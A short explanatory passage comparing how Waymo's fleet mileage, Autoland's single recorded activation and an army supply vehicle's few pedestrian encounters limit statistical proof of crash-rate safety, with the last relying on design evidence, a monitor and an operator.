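Waymo's crash comparison depends on its fleet driving many miles. The fleet now has about 34 injury crashes every three months, so an update that doubled that rate would be noticeable within a quarter. Serious-injury crashes happen only about once in 90 million miles, so Waymo would need several years to confirm that their rate had doubled. Autoland has only one recorded real-world activation, too few to use this method.

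The army's supply vehicle is closer to Autoland than to Waymo in this respect, because it meets only a few dozen pedestrians a month. Its commander can release it in stages and keep recordings, as Waymo does, but will have to rely on the vehicle's design evidence, its monitor and a well-trained operator for most of the assurance that Waymo can get from mileage.
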